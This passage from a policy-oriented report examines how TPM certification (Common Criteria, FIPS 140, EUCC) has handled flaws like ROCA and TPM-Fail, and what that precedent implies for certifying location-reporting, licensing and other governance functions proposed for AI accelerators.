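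A third error, CVE-2025-2884, became public in June 2025. The reference code did not properly check whether a key suited the requested signature method, so a TPM could read memory outside the intended area. AMD supplied updates for the firmware TPMs in its processors. STMicroelectronics has since adopted TCG corrections dated 10 June 2025 for one of its certified chips (Collart, 2026, *ST33TPHF2XSPI TPM Firmware 1.771 ST33TPHF2XI2C TPM Firmware 2.771 Security Target*).

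Such errors fall within the evaluated boundary of a certified chip, because the firmware that processes commands is part of the product. TCG's compliance tests are less likely to expose them, because the mistake was in code that TCG had published. AMD's firmware TPMs had no certificate as of 2023.

### What a survey of 78 firmware versions found

The best evidence about TPMs as a group comes from Svenda and colleagues, who spent seven years collecting data on 78 firmware versions from six makers. They ran detailed tests of elliptic-curve cryptography on 45 of those versions.

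The most serious new flaw was in older Intel firmware TPMs. Nine signatures were enough to recover the private key without timing measurements, so signatures that a computer made years ago could still expose its key. Later Intel firmware did not have the flaw, but Intel had never announced the flaw. Svenda and colleagues could not tell whether the company had fixed it deliberately or by accident.

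Nuvoton's certified chips also had problems in firmware 7.2.2.0. One type of signature used a supposedly random value in which one bit was always 1. This revealed too little for a practical attack, but Svenda and colleagues argue that the evaluation for the chip's 2020 French certificate should have detected it. The firmware also produced anonymous-attestation signatures that did not match any published version of TCG's specification. TCG relies on makers' own compliance tests, which can miss errors like this.

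In the TPM-Fail study, Moghimi and colleagues tested Nuvoton's firmware 1.3.2.8 and found no timing leak in its standard elliptic-curve signatures. Svenda and colleagues later confirmed that result but found timing leaks in two other signature methods and in key generation on the same firmware. Manufacturers' security bulletins often omitted vulnerable versions, and Svenda and colleagues found no explanation of the fixes in the certification documents they inspected.

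### Assurance levels and known vulnerabilities

Janovsky and colleagues tested whether products with higher assurance have fewer flaws. They collected records of 5,356 Common Criteria certificates of all kinds, of which 1,631 were active, and matched them automatically to the US National Vulnerability Database. They found at least one known vulnerability for 362 certificates, or about 7%. About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified.

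The table shows how several assurance requirements correlate with the number of vulnerabilities that became public while a certificate was valid, and with their average severity. A value of 0 means no relationship, and −1 means that higher assurance always goes with fewer or less severe flaws.

| Requirement | Number of flaws | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
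| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage (ATE_COV) | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Flaw handling (ALC_FLR) | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Products certified at higher assurance levels therefore had less severe flaws, but barely fewer of them. The study does not show that evaluation caused the difference, because vendors seek different assurance levels for different kinds of product. Firewalls and operating systems, for example, have different weaknesses regardless of how they are certified.

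The results also apply only loosely to TPMs. Janovsky and colleagues left out smart cards and similar devices because that industry rarely reports flaws to the public vulnerability database. They had found only two distinct vulnerabilities in the category, one of them ROCA, affecting 23 certificates. The category includes at least some TPMs, such as the STMicroelectronics chip in the sec-certs online database entry *ST33TPHF2XSPI & ST33TPHF2XI2C* (2026). A lack of reported vulnerabilities is therefore weak evidence that a TPM is secure.

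### How many TPMs in use have a certificate

No published count gives the share of TPMs in use that are certified. Svenda and colleagues identified 85 Common Criteria and FIPS 140 certificates for TPM 2.0 products up to 2023. Infineon and STMicroelectronics had 30 each, Nuvoton had 23, and the other two were FIPS validations of virtual TPMs from Microsoft.

Intel's and AMD's firmware TPMs had no certificates under either system, and neither did TPMs based on Pluton, a security processor that Microsoft designed for other companies' chips. These three groups account for 50 of the 78 firmware versions in the survey, or 64%. This suggests that uncertified TPMs are common, but the figure is not a market share, because the sample came from university computers, a test cluster and volunteers, and a single firmware version may run on a few machines or on millions. Windows 11 requires a TPM but accepts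 firmware TPMs, so the TPM does not have to be certified.

A separate TPM chip communicates over exposed wires on the circuit board, where an attacker can eavesdrop or alter messages. A firmware TPM runs inside the main processor and avoids this weakness, but it may have others. Researchers have extracted the entire internal state of firmware TPMs in two generations of AMD processors by disturbing the power supply, an attack that takes two to three hours with physical access to the computer. A Common Criteria evaluation would have included tests of resistance to physical tampering.

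### Patches, review and withdrawal

A certificate covers only resistance to a stated level of attacker on the date of issue. This limit can explain why certification missed a flaw when the attack technique is new, as it partly was for ROCA. TPM-Fail used an old technique for which countermeasures were already well established, so the limit does not explain why certification missed it.

When a flaw is found after certification, owners must choose, until the corrected firmware is certified, between a certified version with the flaw and a fixed version without a certificate. Even the fast recertification after ROCA took months. The evaluation causes the delay, since installing new firmware can be simple. STMicroelectronics' ST33TPHF2X, for example, holds two copies of its firmware, so an interrupted update does not disable the chip.

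Common Criteria lets makers extend an existing certificate to cover minor product changes through a maintenance update, without a full evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues studied 25 such updates for products with known vulnerabilities. In one case, the maker left the vulnerable feature in the product and told users to keep it switched off. Another update came three years after certification and fixed three flaws that had been public before the certificate was issued. In several updates, vulnerabilities were dismissed as outside the target of evaluation, but the reasons were in confidential reports.

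Certificates also rarely seem to end early because of a public flaw. The same study found 43 certificates that were valid for less than a year, and only two of those had a known vulnerability. The official lists do not include the reason a certificate ended.

The EUCC has stricter rules on vulnerabilities. Under Implementing Regulation 2024/482, a certificate holder must have a procedure for receiving and handling reports of flaws. If a flaw may affect the certified product, the holder must analyse its impact, including how difficult an attack would be, and report the result to the certification body. If the flaw is exploitable and can be fixed, the holder must propose a remedy. The certification body can then review the certificate and confirm it, replace it with one that has a different scope, or withdraw it. A maker may also have its patching process evaluated in advance, which can speed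 up approval of later fixes.

These duties address the slow and incomplete disclosure that followed ROCA and TPM-Fail. But they depend on somebody finding the flaw, and in the cases above that was usually an outside researcher. ANSSI issued its first EUCC certificates for TPMs only in 2026, so there is little experience of applying the rules to these products.

### Vendors pay for their own evaluations

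A company seeking a certificate pays the laboratory that evaluates its product. Janovsky and colleagues regard this as a conflict of interest, because a laboratory that fails too many products may lose customers. The tests and results are confidential, and the same laboratory usually does any re-evaluation, so outsiders cannot easily check the work.

The main safeguard is the certification body, which in France and Germany does not depend on winning the vendor's business. But its staff mostly review the laboratory's reports and do not repeat its tests, so they may miss an attack the laboratory never tried.

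None of the TPM cases provides direct evidence that payment influenced a result. EUCLEAK went undetected through some 80 evaluations, perhaps because of commercial pressure, but it could equally be because laboratories shared the same methods and relied on earlier certificates for the same library. Public funding would remove the conflict of interest but would not correct those habits. Janovsky and colleagues recommend changes that would help in either case. They say laboratories should automate at least some of their tests and publish those tests with the results, and certification bodies should explain why a certificate has ended.

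## What the precedent offers for AI accelerators

Researchers and legislators have proposed building functions into AI accelerators that report where a chip is, record what it has computed, or stop it from working without permission. Anyone who relies on these functions has the same problem as a server that receives a TPM's attestation, because the chip is far away and its owner may have tampered with it. Certification could supply outside evidence. The TPM precedent fits a small security block inside an accelerator fairly well, but the whole accelerator much less well.

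### The proposed functions

Location reporting is one of the proposals closest to practical use. A server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so

distance ≤ c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light and t is the round-trip time. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,500 km away. The owner can delay a reply and make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make a distant chip seem near. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms and rated the software version of this one as near-term. He cites an estimate that it would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

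The method locates whichever device holds the signing key, so if a smuggler extracts the key from a chip, a computer in an approved country can answer in the chip's place.

With attested usage records, a developer could prove, for example, that a training run stayed below a legal limit on computation, without revealing the model. Nvidia's H100 accelerator already counts operations. However, Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari judges that tamper-resistant counting still needs research and development.

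An operating licence is a signed permission that expires. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a January 2024 paper by Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, describes a chip that would drop to 1% of its performance when its licence ran out. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting the licence check in thousands of separate blocks across the chip. At about 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

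Limits on clustering would stop owners from combining many chips to train a large model. The RAND paper proposed allowing fast connections only within a fixed, authorised group of chips. Ansari calls such limits speculative when built into the chip. They may also lose their value, since startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

### Why anyone would want a certificate

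An export-control agency needs to know that a chip has stayed where its licence allows. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) starts with this use of location reports and suggests that they could later support international agreements on access to AI hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) goes further and proposes chips that could let states make verifiable commitments to each other.

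Under such an agreement, each state would need evidence that the other's chips report accurately. It would also want evidence that the chips in its own data centres contain no hidden means of surveillance or sabotage. TPM evaluations mainly address the first concern, because the protection profile covers threats from outsiders and users, not from the manufacturer.

Chipmakers might have a commercial reason to seek certification. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended that the US Commerce Department grant export licences for different regions according to a chip's security features. Under such a policy, somebody would have to check that the features work.

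### What the proposals take from TPMs and FIPS 140

The CNAS report cites the TPM, which online games use to prevent cheating, as proof that this kind of hardware is already widely used. It proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip to stop the chip from operating without valid firmware and, where required, a licence. For assurance, it recommends technical standards from NIST, government red-teaming (authorised attempts to break the chips) and rewards for people who find flaws. A second report, published that December, repeated the TPM example (CNAS, 2024).

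The most direct use of the certification precedent is in the 2025 reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. This design combines a guarantee processor, which checks how the accelerator is used, with an enclosure that protects the processor and the accelerator from tampering. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists TPM processors among the existing designs that could meet a minimal version of its requirements, and suggests that a process similar to FIPS 140-3 certification could assess the guarantee processor.

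Petrie and Aarne look to level 4, the highest FIPS 140 rating, for the enclosure. When they wrote, four devices sold by IBM and Private Machines had that rating. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne could not say how well the current devices would withstand an attack by a state. The technology would also have to work with accelerators that give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which must be removed either by passing air or liquid through the enclosure or by transferring the heat at its wall.

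FIPS 140 alone would be a weak model for AI accelerators. The ST33KTPM2X reached level 2 with non-invasive security marked "N/A", and an owner who wants to extract a location key would probably try measuring power or emissions early on. Common Criteria, with its AVA_VAN scale, is better suited to testing resistance to such attacks.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to prevent smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. In mid-November 2026 it was not yet law, but it was one of three chip-security bills that might become part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important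 Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026).

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, "to the maximum extent practicable". Rehman, who has no legal training, expected the final text of the defence bill in December. She mainly objects that the committee's text allows "periodic" audits. Unless inspections are random or at very short notice, a company could move chips before the inspectors arrive.

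The act could pass without creating any chip function to certify. Newsroom America lists facility inspections, company attestations and location signals as ways to comply. A company attestation here is a statement by the firm and needs no secure hardware. If the Commerce Department chose location signals, it would have to decide which mechanisms were reliable, and could do so by requiring a particular AVA_VAN level.

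Newsroom America reports that Nvidia already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. But the tool serves the customer, and a regulator would need to know that a dishonest customer could not falsify the results.

### What is already certified

Existing certificates show that laboratories can evaluate a security block inside a much larger chip. *Cryptographic Testing*, the laboratory atsec's list of its FIPS 140 work, includes entries from June 2026 for the Secure Key Store in Apple's processors, at level 2 overall and in some cases level 3 for physical security. *Certificate of Security Evaluation Xuantie TEE version 1.0* (2024), from the industry body GlobalPlatform, covers a trusted execution environment (an isolated area for sensitive code and data) on a chip from the Chinese company T-Head.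 That evaluation used an industry protection profile.

Neither product is a data-centre AI accelerator, and neither certificate covers a governance function. Nvidia's H100 has some of the necessary parts, including keys fused into the chip at manufacture, secure boot and signed attestation reports. But Ansari reports that RAND found these features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Nvidia designed them for cloud customers who share hardware, so a certificate based on that purpose would not cover attacks by an owner who opens the chip.

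Caliptra could give accelerators a common security block. It is an open-source design for a root of trust, the component on which a chip's other security checks depend. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia introduced it in 2022 through the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group for data-centre hardware. Publishing the design does not certify the chips that contain it, because their resistance to physical attack depends on how each company builds the block into silicon. Buyers also need to check what a related certificate covers. For example, Thales advertises FIPS 140-3 level 3 physical protection for the keys that Caliptra chipmakers handle, but this protection applies to Thales's own equipment, not to the chips.

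OCP also runs a review program called SAFE. A vendor hires an approved reviewer to examine a device's firmware, and the resulting short report identifies the exact firmware by its hash. The program suits products with frequent updates, but no public authority signs the report, and it includes no rating comparable to AVA_VAN.

### A small block inside a large chip

A TPM has a limited set of commands, and evaluators can study its whole design. A governance function may depend on the accelerator die, several pieces of firmware, the host computer and the network. Common Criteria can handle a target of that size, since its *Protection Profile for General-Purpose Computing Platforms* covers whole computers, including servers. But an EAL4 evaluation of an entire accelerator would require the manufacturer to disclose most of its design to the laboratory, and the laboratory to repeat much of the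 work for each new generation.

The alternative is to certify a small block once and reuse the result through composite evaluation, as STMicroelectronics did with the microcontroller in its TPM. One of Petrie and Aarne's designs suits this approach. It places the guarantee processor on the only path by which data and instructions enter the accelerator, so the processor can monitor or block traffic without relying on the accelerator's internal operation. They suggest building it into the network card, which other manufacturers can replace.

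Evaluators would still have to confirm, for every accelerator model, that no second path exists. TPM certification leaves the equivalent check to the computer maker, which is why a certified TPM can sign false measurements. A certified operation counter would have the same problem if someone fed it false data. Reuse also spreads errors, as happened with Infineon's cryptographic libraries.

Petrie's thousands of off-switches would be harder to evaluate in this way. Although they avoid a single point of failure, they have no shared barrier to protect them. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for the defences smart cards use against timing, power and voltage attacks. Without those defences, the off-switches would be unlikely to reach AVA_VAN.4.

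### An owner who wants the function to fail

A TPM can also guard against its owner, as a governance function would, although people usually think of it as protecting the owner's keys. The TPM profile already treats the user as a possible attacker, and game developers who use a TPM against cheating distrust the person who bought the computer. Bank cards also protect the issuer's secrets from the cardholder, and Common Criteria laboratories have long experience with smart cards.

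The larger difference is that a TPM's owner can opt out. If the owner switches the TPM off or declines an update, a server may refuse the connection, but the computer still works. An operating licence has value only if the owner cannot opt out. The chip must stop when the licence expires, even if the owner tampers with its clock, and the owner must not be able to keep old firmware to exploit a flaw in it. Petrie and Aarne propose that each licence specify a minimum firmware version. With three-month licences, an owner could still delay a security update for up to three months.

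A profile for licences would also have to protect the accelerator's owner from the licence issuer. An attacker who stole the licensing keys, or a government that misused them, could shut down data centres. The TPM profile has no equivalent threat, because no outside authority can stop a computer by withholding permission from its TPM.

### A state with thousands of samples

A state can put far more effort into an attack than a commercial attacker can. On the main ENISA scales, an attack can score up to 61 points, but a chip needs only 31 to reach AVA_VAN.5, the highest level. A chip with that rating may still be vulnerable to an attack that takes several kinds of expert, custom-built equipment and more than 100 samples. A state that buys accelerators by the thousand already has enough samples for such an attack.

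The scoring also assumes that the attacker repeats the attack on one more chip, but a state might have to repeat it on thousands to hide a large training run. Ansari therefore considers physical attacks on individual chips impractical at scale, even for states, and sees more danger in a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture. That reasoning holds only if every chip has its own secrets, because one extracted key that worked for all chips would defeat the whole system.

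For these reasons, several proposals do not rely on the chip alone. Petrie and Aarne think that evidence of tampering is enough for verification if inspectors examine a random sample of chips, because an owner could not secretly open many of them. Enforcement is harder because a state that openly breaks an agreement does not care about leaving traces, so the enclosure would have to disable the accelerator before anyone could defeat the controls. An AVA_VAN.5 certificate could reasonably support a verification system with inspections, but it would be weak evidence that the controls would hold against a state that had openly broken the agreement.

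### Evaluation and release schedules

After the ROCA vulnerability, recertifying Infineon's TPM firmware took months. Accelerator makers release new hardware often and update firmware between releases, so a certificate for a complete accelerator could soon be out of date.

Developing and deploying the hardware would take longer than the evaluation. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to add integrated flexHEG components to all leading designs, and a further 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for the most advanced AI development. Developers could certify the security block during the design period if they settled its design early and kept it stable across generations.

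Firmware on the block would still need occasional fixes. The EUCC provides for evaluating patching in advance, and a quick review similar to OCP SAFE could also cover the changes until the full evaluation was finished. Regulators would have to decide beforehand whether a chip with an urgent but uncertified fix still complied.

### Who writes the profile

TCG's members wrote the TPM profile for their own products. If accelerator vendors wrote the profile for governance functions, they would also be writing the rules for restrictions on their own sales.

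In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could implement them. Nothing was in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. If Foster's account is accurate, basing a protection profile on the industry's public view of what is feasible would make its requirements too weak.

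A public body could specify the threats and the AVA_VAN level, while vendors advise on the technical requirements. CNAS's proposal for a NIST-led working group, with a technical panel from industry and academia, would suit this arrangement. Governments in an agreement between rivals would need the same caution about each other. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state could use its part in the design work to introduce a subtle weakness.

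### Certificates from a state that others distrust

Companies seek certificates across political divides. TrustCB's *Certification Report Secure Chip CIU9872B_01 V1.0 with IC Dedicated Software V1.0* records that SGS Brightsight, a Dutch laboratory, evaluated a chip from CEC Huada, a Beijing company, under the Dutch scheme. A company that wants foreign customers has good reason to accept a foreign evaluation, but a government deciding whether a rival's accelerators contain a backdoor has much less reason to accept the rival's certificate, especially when the detailed test results are confidential.

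Open designs would reduce the need to trust the manufacturer. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the guarantee processor's design and comparing it with physical scans of randomly selected chips. They also suggest installing three processors from different manufacturers and acting on the result that at least two of them produce. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) likewise seeks chips that users could trust without trusting the manufacturer, since attestation in current trusted execution environments requires that trust.

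Under the smartcard rules, a secret design can earn up to 11 points that a public one cannot, so a public design must reach the same rating through the time, skill and equipment an attack requires. That rating would arguably be more trustworthy, because it would not depend on keeping the design secret from a foreign intelligence service.

The states could also set up a joint laboratory, where evaluators from each side tested the same samples and both governments signed the certificate. They would have to share attack methods they might prefer to keep for their own use. A more limited arrangement would let each state test randomly chosen chips in its own laboratory and reject the design if it found a flaw, without disclosing its attack method.

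### Illustration: a profile for location reporting

A hypothetical protection profile for accelerators would cover a security block on the accelerator die, with its firmware, signing key and random number generator, but not the servers that time its replies. The assets would be the private key, the link between that key and one particular accelerator, and the integrity of the firmware. The profile would take from the TPM profile the threats of physical tampering (T.Hack_Physical), leakage through power or emissions (T.Leak), faulty key generation and replay. The new threats would be that an owner separates the block from the accelerator and leaves it in an approved country, makes a computer elsewhere answer for the chip, or predicts the random number and replies early to seem closer. The profile would also add the assumptions that the servers' positions and clocks are accurate, that a registry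 records which key belongs to which accelerator, and that inspectors occasionally check the hardware. The assurance package would be EAL4 with ALC_DVS.2 and ALC_FLR.2, as for a TPM, but with AVA_VAN.5 in place of AVA_VAN.4, because the owner has permanent physical access and may have the backing of a state. Most of the laboratory's work on keys and leakage would follow existing TPM practice, but tests of the link between the block and a working accelerator would have to be developed.
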